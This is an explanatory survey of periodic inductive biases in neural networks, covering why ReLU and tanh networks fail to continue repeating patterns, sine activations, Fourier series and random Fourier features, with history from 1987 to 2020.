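# Periodic inductive biases in neural networks: sine activations and Fourier features for learning repeating patterns

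## What a periodic bias is, and why ordinary networks do not continue a repeating pattern

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets so that the function's output matches example data. Many of the quantities people want to predict with these networks repeat, such as tides, daily temperatures, electricity demand and the voltage of a heartbeat. An ordinary network can usually reproduce a repeating pattern within the range of its examples, but beyond that range its output continues in a straight line or settles at a constant. An inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to prefer one function over another when both fit the data. A periodic inductive bias, or periodic bias, is a feature of a network or its training that favours functions that repeat. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to supply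 this bias with sines and cosines. They have differed over whether a person should fix the frequencies in advance, training should adjust them along with the other weights, or a separate search should look for them.

### Periods, frequencies and harmonics

A function $f$ is periodic with period $T$ if $f(x+T)=f(x)$ for every $x$. Its frequency is the number of repetitions per unit of input, $1/T$. Formulas mostly use the angular frequency $\omega = 2\pi/T$, because $\sin(\omega x)$ then has period $T$. The phase is how far along its cycle the wave is at the origin. For example, a temperature that swings between 10 and 20 degrees once a day and peaks at four in the afternoon follows $15 + 5\cos(2\pi(t-16)/24)$, with $t$ in hours. The period is 24 hours, and the phase puts the peak at hour 16.

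Real daily curves are lopsided, with a quick climb after sunrise and a slow decline overnight. A Fourier series copes with this by adding up waves. Any reasonably smooth function with period $T$ equals a sum

$$f(x)=a_0+\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\left[a_m\cos\frac{2\pi m x}{T}+b_m\sin\frac{2\pi m x}{T}\right].$$

The frequencies in this sum, called harmonics, are whole-number multiples of the base frequency $1/T$. For a daily pattern, the harmonics have periods of 24, 12, 8 and 6 hours, and so on. A square wave that alternates between 1 and −1 with period $2\pi$ has only odd harmonics: $\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x+\frac{1}{3}\sin 3x+\frac{1}{5}\sin 5x+\dots\right)$.

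A sum of harmonics repeats exactly with the base period, whatever the amplitudes, because each frequency is a whole-number multiple of the base frequency. The sum $\cos x+\cos(\sqrt{2}\,x)$ never repeats, because it equals 2 only at $x=0$. A sum with frequencies 1 and 2.01 looks periodic for a few cycles before its shape slowly changes.

### The multilayer perceptron

An ordinary network here means a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each of its units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A layer is a row of such units, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The most common activation is ReLU, $\max(0,x)$. A ReLU unit with weight 2 and bias −1 computes $\max(0,2x-1)$, which is zero up to $x=0.5$ and then rises with slope 2. The older activation tanh is an S-shaped curve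 that runs from −1 to 1. Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. Training does not change the activation function, so a trained MLP is always some combination of stretched and shifted copies of one shape.

### Fitting a pattern and continuing it

The training window is the range of inputs that the training examples cover. Prediction inside it is interpolation and prediction outside it is extrapolation, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained an MLP with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on one period of the sine function, from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, and tested it on the next period, from $\pi$ to $3\pi$. The average error was 0.3% of the average size of the target inside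 the window and 155.9% outside it, which is worse than the 100% error of a model that always outputs zero. An identical network given the pair $(\sin x,\cos x)$ instead of $x$ had an error of 0.3% both inside and outside the window.

(Even the fit can fail if the pattern repeats many times. Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, could not get an MLP to fit a wave with 24 cycles across its range from the raw number, a result in line with spectral bias, the tendency of ordinary networks to learn slow variation before rapid variation.)

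The universal approximation theorem, the best-known theorem about neural networks, does not help with extrapolation because it covers only a bounded range of inputs. Within such a range, an MLP with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that deep ReLU networks can approximate functions like sine on $[-1,1]$ with an error that falls at least as fast as $e^{-\beta\sqrt{N}}$, where $N$ is the size of the network and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Over an unbounded range, uniform approximation cannot usually be expected without conditions on how the function grows or decays, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2023) lists sine among the common functions that networks cannot approximate uniformly over the whole real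 line without an activation function designed for the purpose.

The data cannot make up for this, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many continuations, and choosing among them requires an assumption. Aguilar and colleagues compare sine with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, $x-\frac{x^3}{6}+\frac{x^5}{120}-\frac{x^7}{5040}+\frac{x^9}{362880}$. The two curves stay within about 0.007 of each other between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $3\pi$ sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar and colleagues also prove that, with enough measurement noise, no test limited to the original interval can reliably tell such functions apart.

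### How much data a periodic function needs

Suppose we assume only that a function repeats, with an unknown period. *Periodic Signal Recovery with Regularized Sine Neural Networks* (Robin, Scaman and Lelarge, 2022) states that a window holding at least two periods is then enough to identify the function. More exactly, let $f$ be a continuous function with period $T$, observed without noise at every point of the window $[0,R]$, where $R\ge 2T$. Then $f$ is the only continuous function with a period of at most $R/2$ that matches the observations.

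The core of the proof is short. Let $g$ be a rival with period $t\le R/2$ that matches $f$ throughout the window. Take any $x$ and shift it by a whole number of $g$'s periods to a point $v$ between 0 and $t$. Both $v$ and $v+T$ lie in the window, since neither exceeds $R/2+R/2$. Therefore

$$g(x)=g(v)=f(v)=f(v+T)=g(v+T)=g(x+T).$$

So $g$ also repeats with period $T$, and two functions with period $T$ that agree over one full period agree everywhere.

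Observing one period is not enough to determine how a pattern continues. A single cycle of $\sin(2\pi x)$ on $[0,1]$ could repeat immediately, or it could stay at zero for half a unit before repeating, with period 1.5. Fine and Wilf proved a discrete version in 1965, as Wang, Mignosi and Shallit (2001) recount in *Variations on a Theorem of Fine & Wilf*. If two sequences with periods $h$ and $k$ agree for their first $h+k-\gcd(h,k)$ terms, where gcd is the greatest common divisor, they agree forever, and no smaller number of terms guarantees this. For example, the sequences ABABAB… and ABAABA…, with periods 2 and 3, share their first three terms but differ at the fourth. If they also shared the fourth, A and B would have to be equal.

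The condition of Robin and colleagues is less reassuring in practice than it sounds, because it assumes a complete, noiseless curve. If samples are taken at multiples of a regular spacing $d$, they fit $\sin(\omega x)$ and $\sin((\omega+2\pi/d)x)$ equally well, because the two functions are equal at those points. Noise also makes the period harder to estimate accurately, and even a small error in frequency causes a misalignment that grows with distance, called phase drift. A prediction whose frequency is 1% off is half a cycle out of step after 50 periods. However, if the period is known beforehand, one cycle of data is enough, which is how the network with $(\sin x,\cos x)$ as its input could succeed after training on a single period.

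### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

An ordinary MLP has no way of making the periodic assumption, and with ReLU a very small network is enough to see why. Take as the target a triangle wave that climbs from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 over every unit of $x$. Two ReLU units copy its first tooth exactly:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2).$$

From 0 to 0.5 only the first unit is active, and the output rises with slope 2. At 0.5 the second unit becomes active and adds a slope of −4, so the output falls with slope −2 and reaches 0 at $x=1$. The output should then rise again to repeat the pattern, but no other unit changes the slope, so it keeps falling forever. A third unit could add $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)$ to flatten the line from $x=1$, or $\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-4)$ to start the second tooth.

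| $x$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle wave | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two units | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Plus $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus $\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-4)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A fourth unit would correct the second tooth, but the error would then start half a period later. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one kink, so the number of teeth the network can produce is proportional to the number of units.

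Deep networks can produce the same number of teeth with far fewer units than shallow ones. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a standard construction that repeatedly feeds the three-unit hat (the version that stays flat after $x=1$) into another copy of itself. With $k$ hidden layers of three units, the result has $2^{k-1}$ teeth on $[0,1]$, so ten layers, or 30 units, produce 512 teeth. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) proves that $l$ layers of $m$ units, with an activation function of $t$ straight pieces, produce at most $(tm)^l$ pieces. ReLU has two pieces, so the limit for ten layers of three units is about 60 million. That limit is large but finite, and the network with 512 teeth outputs zero for every $x$ above 1.

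Robin and colleagues state the general result that if a ReLU network with finitely many weights computes a periodic function of one variable, the function is constant. The network computes a line $ax+b$ beyond its last kink. If the function repeats with period $T$, then $a(x+T)+b=ax+b$, so $aT=0$ and the slope $a$ is 0. The function is therefore constant beyond the last kink. Every other point is a whole number of periods away from some point beyond that kink, so the function is constant everywhere.

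The proposition allows a network to stay close to the wave for a thousand periods before going straight, which would be good enough for most purposes, as Robin and colleagues concede. In their experiments, though, ReLU networks failed within the first period outside the training window, despite fitting the wave well inside it. The training data were 1,000 noiseless samples of $\cos(2x+\pi/12)$ from a window of length 10, which is a little over three periods and so enough to determine the wave.

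### The same result for tanh and its relatives

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved two theorems that cover any number of inputs and any fixed depth and width. Choose a direction $u$ (a vector of length 1) and move away from the origin along it, so that the input is $zu$ with $z$ growing. For a ReLU network there are a matrix $W_u$ and a vector $b_u$, dependent on the direction, such that

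$$\lim_{z\to\infty}\left\|f_{\mathrm{ReLU}}(zu)-zW_u u-b_u\right\|=0.$$

For a tanh network there is a constant vector $v_u$ such that

$$\lim_{z\to\infty}\left\|f_{\tanh}(zu)-v_u\right\|=0.$$

As $z$ grows, the output of a ReLU network becomes a straight line, and the output of a tanh network approaches a constant. In the tanh network, the weighted sum inside each first-layer unit goes to plus or minus infinity, or stays constant if it does not depend on $z$, so each unit's output approaches a fixed value. The later layers then receive nearly constant inputs and give a nearly constant output. In the ReLU network, each first-layer unit eventually stays either on or off, which makes the layer linear, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

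These proofs use only the activation function's behaviour at very large inputs, so they also apply to functions that differ from ReLU or tanh near zero but resemble them far away. Examples include Swish, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU in both directions, and Leaky ReLU, which Ziyin and colleagues also name and which keeps a slight slope for negative inputs. Switching from one standard activation to another therefore changes only how the network fails. Predicting a constant is a milder failure than predicting a sloping line. Against a sine wave of height 1, the best constant has a mean squared error of one half, equal to the wave's variance, whereas the error of a sloping line grows without limit.

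In the accompanying experiment, Ziyin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on four targets: $x$, $\tanh x$, $\sin x$ and $x^2$. They took training points from $[-5,5]$, leaving a gap at $[-1,1]$ to test interpolation as well, and plotted the median and spread of 21 runs. The ReLU networks diverged outside the window and the tanh networks levelled off. Neither kind recovered the sine wave, in the gap or beyond the ends. However, $[-5,5]$ holds only about 1.6 periods of sine, fewer than the two needed to determine an arbitrary periodic function. ReLU networks also failed in the runs of Robin and colleagues, which had more than three periods in the window, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure.

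Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, compared activation functions on a curve that does not repeat, the settlement of a building into clay. Kumar trained three MLPs, with the same architecture except for the activation function, on the same 20 measurements taken over two years. All three fitted the data to within 2 or 3 mm. For year ten, when the true settlement was 99.3 mm, the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm, and the tanh and sigmoid networks about 60 mm. Kumar also tried a physics-informed network, whose training penalises violations of a known differential equation, on a damped oscillation. The equation was correct, but the penalty was applied only at points up to time 1. The network matched the solution up to that time and had lost the oscillation by time 2.

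### How soon the line begins

Both theorems of Ziyin and colleagues concern a limit but do not establish how far away it is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, measured this distance for trained ReLU networks. They fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions along randomly chosen directions outside the data. The coefficient of determination $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect linear fit, always exceeded 0.99, so the networks became linear almost at the edge of the training window.

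They also proved how quickly a two-layer ReLU network approaches linear behaviour away from the data. The slope between $x_0=tv$ and a point further along the direction $v$ comes within $\epsilon$ of a constant once $t$ is of order $1/\epsilon$. The theorem assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights on a certain scale and learns in infinitesimal steps. No real network satisfies this, although they saw the same linear behaviour across many depths, widths and learning rates. Counting kinks alone does not rule out a finite ReLU network with millions of kinks beyond the data, but the theorem adds that gradient descent does not put them there.

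Their ReLU networks failed on cosine, among other targets. In a smaller set of tests with other activations, MLPs extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target. Tanh networks continued a tanh curve, given a wide enough window, and cosine networks continued a cosine. The cosine networks were hard to train on high-dimensional inputs, so the reported results cover only one and two dimensions.

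None of these theorems covers the Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, but it has a related weakness. In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Transformers could memorise periodic training data but did not generalise to combinations of periods absent from it.

### Where a period can go

Designers can add the missing periodicity by mapping the input through periodic functions, using a periodic activation function, or taking the input modulo a period.

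An input map $v$ replaces $x$ with periodic functions of $x$ before the network receives it. The pair $(\sin\omega x,\cos\omega x)$ places every input on a circle, and inputs one period $L$ apart land on the same point, so extrapolation along the line becomes interpolation around the circle. The output is exactly periodic because if $v(x+L)=v(x)$, then $f(v(x+L))=f(v(x))$ for any function $f$, including any network. Dong and Ni (2020), in *A Method for Representing Periodic Functions and Enforcing Exactly Periodic Boundary Conditions*, used this fact to solve differential equations on repeating domains. Their first layer computes $\sigma(A\cos(\omega x+\phi)+c)$, where $\sigma$ is an ordinary activation such as tanh. Training adjusts $A$, $\phi$ and $c$, while $\omega=2\pi/L$ stays fixed, so $L$ must be known in advance. A single frequency is enough because the nonlinearity creates the harmonics,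 much as squaring a cosine doubles its frequency: $\cos^2 x=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\cos 2x$.

The input can also be mapped through periodic functions other than sines. Powell and colleagues rescaled the input to lie between 0 and 1 and fed the network its binary digits, each of which is a square wave in $x$. They trained on inputs below 0.7 and tested on the rest. With 24 cycles across the range, the same MLP could continue sine, triangle, sawtooth and square waves using either the binary digits or a set of sines and cosines at doubling frequencies. With about 22.6 cycles, only the binary version worked, and with 17, both did badly. They do not propose a mechanism, and the method works only within the rescaled range.

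With a periodic activation function such as sine, each unit computes $\sin(wx+b)$, where $w$ is the frequency and $b$ is the phase. A layer of these units can form a truncated Fourier series, and gradient descent can change the frequencies along with the other parameters, so the period does not have to be known in advance. But nothing keeps the learned frequencies in whole-number ratios, and Robin and colleagues found that a plain sine network, trained in the usual way, still failed outside its training window. Ziyin and colleagues proposed a compromise named Snake, $x+\sin^2 x$, which adds a periodic term to a linear one.

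Taking the input modulo a period $p$ means keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. With a period of 24 hours, for example, hour 27.5 becomes hour 3.5. An ordinary ReLU network can then learn one cycle, and its output repeats because the remainder does. Unlike a position on a circle, the remainder jumps from $p$ back to 0, so the network must learn from the data to match its outputs at the two ends of the cycle. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, built such networks with a separate linear part that receives the raw $x$ and models any trend. They distinguish three tasks of increasing difficulty: fitting a periodic signal, extrapolating it with an approximately known period, and extrapolating it when the period itself has to be learned. For the hardest task, they trained a population of networks, each with its own guess at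 the period, and used the guesses that fitted best to generate new ones, instead of learning $p$ by gradient descent.

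## The first networks with sine units, 1987 to 2017

Sine units are almost as old as backpropagation, the procedure that computes how each weight in a layered network affects the error so that gradient descent can train the network. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986. Lapedes and Farber (1987) described a network with sine units in *Nonlinear Signal Processing Using Neural Networks* and credited a 1986 conference paper by Baum with an earlier use.

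### Adjustable frequencies and fixed ones

Lapedes and Farber worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory on predicting chaotic signals. Their usual unit was a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, which they wrote as $g(x)=\frac{1}{2}(1+\tanh x)$. They proposed replacing it with

$$g(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sin(p_1x)\right),$$

where $p_1$ is a constant. A network with one hidden layer then outputs a sum of terms $a_i\,g(b_ix+c_i)$, with amplitudes $a_i$, frequencies $b_i$ and phases $c_i$. Lapedes and Farber called this a generalized Fourier decomposition, because training adjusts the frequencies as well as the amplitudes.

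They gave error figures only for sigmoids, not for sine units. Five sigmoid units, trained on 1,000 pairs of successive values from the chaotic rule $x(t+1)=4x(t)[1-x(t)]$, predicted the next value with a typical error of 0.014% of the series' standard deviation. They reported that sine often led to "numerical problems, and nonglobal minima". A nonglobal, or local, minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although a better setting exists. The problem had not occurred with sigmoids in any of their simulations.

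Sine units also would not have given these networks a periodic bias in time. The networks' inputs were past values of the signal, so a sine unit's output would have repeated as the signal's value increased, regardless of the time.

Gallant and White (1988), in *There Exists a Neural Network That Does Not Make Avoidable Mistakes*, fixed the frequencies by hand. Their activation function was the "cosine squasher", which Zhumekenov, Uteuliyeva and colleagues (2019), in *Fourier Neural Networks*, write as

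$$\sigma(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x<-\frac{\pi}{2}\\[2pt] \frac{1}{2}\left[\cos\left(x+\frac{3\pi}{2}\right)+1\right] & -\frac{\pi}{2}\le x\le\frac{\pi}{2}\\[2pt] 1 & x>\frac{\pi}{2}.\end{cases}$$

Because $\cos(x+3\pi/2)=\sin x$, the middle piece is Lapedes and Farber's unit with $p_1=1$. The squasher keeps one rising half-cycle and is flat on either side. Two squashers make a full cycle of cosine:

$$2\left[\sigma\left(x+\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right)-\sigma\left(x-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right)\right]-1=\cos x\qquad\text{for }-\pi\le x\le\pi.$$

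Outside that range the left side stays at −1, and each further cycle needs two more units, much as each tooth of the triangle wave needed more ReLU units. If the connections from input to hidden layer are fixed to produce harmonics, the network computes a truncated Fourier series, and training fits only the amplitudes. Gallant and White concluded that, with enough units, the network can approximate any square-integrable function to any accuracy.

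The result mattered more for approximation theory than for periodic data. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) noted that earlier constructions from squashing functions had needed either two hidden layers or a continuum of hidden units. They proved universal approximation for squashing functions in general, so the cosine shape was not essential. The cosine shape does not appear to improve the rate of approximation either. Zhumekenov and colleagues cite a 1994 proof that the squared error of cosine-squasher networks falls in proportion to $1/n$ for sufficiently smooth functions, where $n$ is the number of hidden units, and a 1993 proof of the same order for sigmoidal activations generally. In 2007, random Fourier features again fixed the frequencies and fitted the amplitudes, with the frequencies drawn at random.

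### Parity and other logical functions

A periodic unit has an advantage on the parity problem, which is to decide whether an odd or even number of binary inputs equal 1. A single cosine unit with all its weights equal to 1 solves it, because $\cos\left(\pi(x_1+\dots+x_N)\right)$ is 1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. A single sigmoid unit cannot alternate like this because its output only increases with the weighted sum of its inputs.

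Leerink, Giles and colleagues (1995), in *Product Unit Learning*, tested whether training could find those weights. A product unit multiplies powers of its inputs, $\prod_i x_i^{w_i}$. When the inputs are −1 or 1, the real part of this product is a cosine of a weighted sum, $\cos(\pi\sum_i w_ix_i)$, where $x_i$ is now 1 for an input of −1 and 0 for an input of 1. The researchers trained a network with one hidden product unit ten times by each of three methods, for at most 1,000 iterations per run.

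| Inputs | Backpropagation: runs solved | Simulated annealing: runs solved | Random search: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The random search gave each weight in turn a new random value and kept that value if the error fell. With ten inputs, it needed 74 iterations on average. Simulated annealing works similarly but sometimes accepts a change that raises the error, and does so less often as it proceeds.

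Backpropagation did badly even after Leerink and colleagues corrected one cause of failure. The customary small initial weights put a cosine unit near the top of its curve, where the slope is almost zero and gradient descent barely changes the weights. They drew the weights from between −2 and 2 instead, but local minima remained. A single product unit could represent 208 of the 256 logical functions of three inputs. Backpropagation alone learned 189 on average, but restarting it with new random weights every 120 iterations learned all 208. These problems were tiny, with at most 11 weights, and a large share of the possible weight settings solves parity, so random search could find a solution easily.

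Silvescu (1999), in *Fourier Neural Networks*, used a product of cosines, one for each input:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\sum_i c_i\prod_{j=1}^{n}\cos(\omega_{ij}x_j+\phi_{ij})\right).$$

Gradient descent adjusted the frequencies $\omega_{ij}$ as well as the phases and amplitudes. To argue for adaptive frequencies, Silvescu used the example of a signal made of two waves with frequencies 9/20 and 11/20. A discrete Fourier transform whose frequencies are multiples of 1/10 includes neither, so it spreads the signal over all its coefficients, whereas an adaptive network should find the two exact values. The experiments used logical functions instead and did not test that claim. They covered all 256 logical functions of three variables and all 512 ways of assigning 0 or 1 to the cells of a 3 × 3 matrix. With two terms in the sum, the network converged on average more than 100 times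 faster than a conventional network with eight hidden units. Of the 65,536 functions on a 4 × 4 matrix, 64% needed only one random initialisation and 99% needed at most ten, but the hardest took 65.

This speed is hard to attribute to the cosine. Silvescu's training included an extra step that grew larger when progress stalled and reportedly sped up convergence by a few orders of magnitude, but Silvescu does not say whether the conventional networks were trained with it too. The inputs to the three-variable functions are also only ever 0 or 1, so the cosine of each input takes just two values, and a straight line could pass through both. On these functions, the network therefore relies on multiplication and makes no use of the cosine's repetition.

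Sopena, Romero and Alquézar (1999), in *Neural networks with periodic and monotonic activation functions*, reported even larger speedups on a wide range of classification benchmarks. Their hidden units applied sine to the usual weighted sum, $\sin(w\cdot x+b)$, and learned as much as 150 to 500 times faster than sigmoid units when both were trained with backpropagation. The speedup depended on an appropriate choice of initial parameters, which fits Leerink and colleagues' experience with small weights. The learning rate also mattered. *Learnability of periodic activation functions*, a theoretical analysis of training on one example at a time, links the critical learning rate to features of the activation such as its wave number.

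### One parameter, any labelling

The ability to alternate can make accuracy on new points harder to guarantee. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. If the dimension is infinite, a perfect fit to the training labels doesn't guarantee accuracy on new points, because the family could have fitted any labels. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) gives the standard example, the classifiers $\mathrm{sgn}(\sin(ax))$ with the single parameter $a$, which have infinite VC dimension even when the inputs are whole numbers.

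For example, the single number $a=101\pi$ does this for the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with the labels +, − and +.

| $x$ | $ax$ | $\sin(ax)$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10.1\pi$ | 0.31 | + |
| 0.01 | $1.01\pi$ | −0.03 | − |
| 0.001 | $0.101\pi$ | 0.31 | + |

The method works for any number of points $10^{-1},10^{-2},\dots,10^{-k}$ and any labels. It starts with $a/\pi=1$ and adds $10^i$ for each point $10^{-i}$ that should be negative. At a given point $10^{-j}$, the contributions from larger $i$ are multiples of $10\pi$, which are whole turns and leave the sine unchanged. The contribution from $i=j$ is exactly $\pi$, half a turn, which reverses the sign. The remaining terms add up to less than $0.12\pi$, too little to change the sign. The classifier has therefore memorised the labels as the decimal digits of $a/\pi$.

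This takes very high frequencies, with $a/\pi$ having to reach about 11 billion to produce every labelling of ten such points. Leerink and colleagues mention a learning algorithm for a single sine unit that used the same effect, and note that the numerical precision it needs limits the number of inputs and the size of the training set.

Capping the frequency removes the problem. If $a$ cannot exceed $B$ and the inputs lie between 0 and $R$, then $\sin(ax)$ changes sign at most $BR/\pi$ times. Labelling $n$ points alternately + and − takes $n-1$ changes, so the VC dimension is at most $1+BR/\pi$. The example also depends on unevenly spaced points. No value of $a$ gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels +, +, − and +. The first two labels put $a$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, up to multiples of $2\pi$, and the third narrows this to between $\pi/3$ and $\pi/2$, where $\sin(4a)$ is negative.

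The VC dimension is also finite if the inputs are whole numbers with an upper limit. For whole-number $x$, adding $2\pi$ to $a$ does not change $\sin(ax)$, so only values of $a$ from 0 to $2\pi$ matter. Over that range $\sin(ax)$ is zero $2x$ times for each $x$, which gives $M(M+1)$ zeros in total for the inputs 1 to $M$. The labelling can change only at a zero. For inputs up to 1,000 this allows about two million labellings, fewer than $2^{21}$, so the VC dimension is at most 20. Huang and Li prove a general version for two-layer sine networks with bounded whole-number inputs. The Natarajan dimension of these networks, a measure of capacity for several classes, grows at most in proportion to the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. The infinite VC dimension is therefore a reason to restrict frequencies or inputs, but it is not evidence that sine networks of ordinary size must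 overfit.

### Taming the waves

By 2016, networks with sine units had learned some tasks quickly but had a reputation for being difficult to train. *Taming the Waves* (Parascandolo, Huttunen and Virtanen, 2016) offered an explanation for both.

The difficulty comes from the shape of the loss, the training error as a function of the weights. Suppose a single sine unit has to match a wave over a fixed window. If its frequency is slightly wrong, it drifts out of step with the wave before the window ends. If its frequency is further off, the two come partly back into step elsewhere in the window, and the error dips again. The loss therefore has one deep, narrow minimum at the right frequency and many shallow minima on both sides. Gradient descent that starts among the shallow minima usually settles in the nearest one. Lapedes and Farber had encountered such minima 29 years earlier but did not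 explain what caused them.

Parascandolo and colleagues found that sine networks trained successfully to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection made little use of the sine's periodicity. The weighted sums entering the units stayed mostly between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, where the sine only rises. A truncated sine, held constant outside that interval, did about as well. This function is the cosine squasher rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and it resembles tanh. At an input of 1, sine is 0.84 and tanh is 0.76. A sine network whose weighted sums stay in this interval is therefore no more likely than a tanh network to continue a repeating pattern.

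The finding changes how one should read the earlier speed records, since one cannot tell from a benchmark score whether a network used the repetition. In another MNIST experiment, *Generalizing the Convolution Operator in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) compared activations placed after the convolution layers of an image network. Sine reached 99.146% accuracy, significantly better than sigmoid and tanh but not significantly better than ReLU. With no activation there, the network still reached 99.066%. Jeong and Kim (2025), in *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?*, also concluded that the gains from sine units in a newer design do not come from sine's periodicity.

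Parascandolo and colleagues found that networks learning to carry out algorithms could learn faster with sine than with the usual monotonic activations, so whether sine has an advantage over tanh depends on the task.

### Waves in time, and a comparison

For a forecast, the repetition has to be in time. Godfrey and Gashler (2017), in *Neural Decomposition of Time-Series Data for Effective Generalization*, built a model for this purpose, of the form

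$$x(t)=\sum_k a_k\sin(w_kt+\phi_k)+g(t),$$

where $g$ stands for units with nonperiodic activations that capture linear trends and other parts of the signal that do not repeat. They combined careful initial weights with regularisation, a penalty in training that favours simple models. Their tests included monthly airline passengers, US unemployment, ozone levels in Los Angeles and an unevenly sampled record of oxygen isotopes from an Indian cave. They report that the model outperformed several popular forecasting methods, among them LSTM, a recurrent neural network, and the statistical method ARIMA. The extra measures matter to the comparison with plain sine networks, which Robin and colleagues later found to fail outside the training window. Sine units supplied the form of the answer, but Godfrey and Gashler also controlled where training started and which solutions it preferred.

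Zhumekenov and colleagues compared several of the early designs with an ordinary sigmoid network: the cosine squasher, Silvescu's products, and a 2013 network by Liu that adds sines and cosines with trainable frequencies. All the networks had one hidden layer of 100 to 800 units. The sigmoid network had the lowest error on one of the two artificial targets, $|x|$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. In theory, a Fourier series with fixed harmonics is much better still, because its squared error falls as fast as $1/n^3$ with the number of terms $n$, while the measured error of the networks fell roughly as $1/n^{0.48}$. Zhumekenov and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since the series is computed from the function itself and the networks are trained only on samples.

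In 100 dimensions the order reversed. The target was 1 inside a ball of radius 1 and 0 outside it, with inputs drawn from a ball of radius 2. The networks' error fell roughly as $1/n^{0.33}$, compared with a bound of $1/n^{0.01}$ for the Fourier series. Halving that bound would take $2^{100}$ times as many terms. A fixed grid of harmonics has to cover every combination of the 100 coordinates, whereas training can orient a network's few units in whichever directions are useful. However, the measured rate may be unreliable. Zhumekenov and colleagues say they sampled the inputs uniformly. If they mean uniformly by volume, only one point in $2^{100}$ would fall inside the smaller ball, so all 500,000 training labels would almost certainly have been 0.

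On real-world data, none of the Fourier networks beat the sigmoid network. Gallant and White's network, whose activation function does not repeat, was the best of the Fourier networks overall.

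## Fourier features: fixed frequencies at the input, 2007 to 2020

Gallant and White had chosen their fixed frequencies by hand, but Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, drew theirs at random. Their goal was to speed up kernel machines, not to model repetition. Kernel machines predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. A kernel $k(x,y)$ measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the $N$ examples, $f(x)=\sum_i c_i\,k(x_i,x)$. Training needs the similarity of every pair of examples, so with half a million examples it could take days.

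### A kernel as an average of cosines

Many kernels are shift-invariant, which means that they depend only on the difference $x-y$. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, for example, is 1 when the inputs are equal and about 0.01 when they are 3 apart. By a theorem of Bochner, every continuous kernel of this type, scaled so that $k(0)=1$, is an average of cosines:

$$k(x-y)=\mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\cos\omega(x-y)\right].$$

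The frequency $\omega$ follows a probability distribution that is the Fourier transform of the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel above, this distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A narrower kernel needs a wider spread of frequencies.

Rahimi and Recht replaced the exact average with the average over $D$ randomly drawn frequencies. The identity $\cos\omega(x-y)=\cos\omega x\cos\omega y+\sin\omega x\sin\omega y$ then separates $x$ from $y$. If

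$$z(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\left[\cos\omega_1x,\dots,\cos\omega_Dx,\ \sin\omega_1x,\dots,\sin\omega_Dx\right],$$

the dot product $z(x)\cdot z(y)$ is approximately $k(x-y)$. A linear model with $z(x)$ as its input therefore approximates the kernel machine, and training fits only the amplitudes. For any given pair of inputs, the probability of an error of $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-D\epsilon^2/2}$. About 740 frequencies are enough to come within 0.1 with 95% probability, however many dimensions the input has.

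On a dataset of 32,000 examples, a model with 500 random frequencies reached a test error of 14.9% in 9 seconds, while an exact kernel machine took 7 minutes to reach 15.1%. On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, a model with 5,000 frequencies reached an error of 11.6% in 71 minutes, while the exact machine took 44 hours but reached 2.2%. Rahimi and Recht concluded that Fourier features suit tasks that rely on smooth interpolation better than tasks that require memorising local detail.

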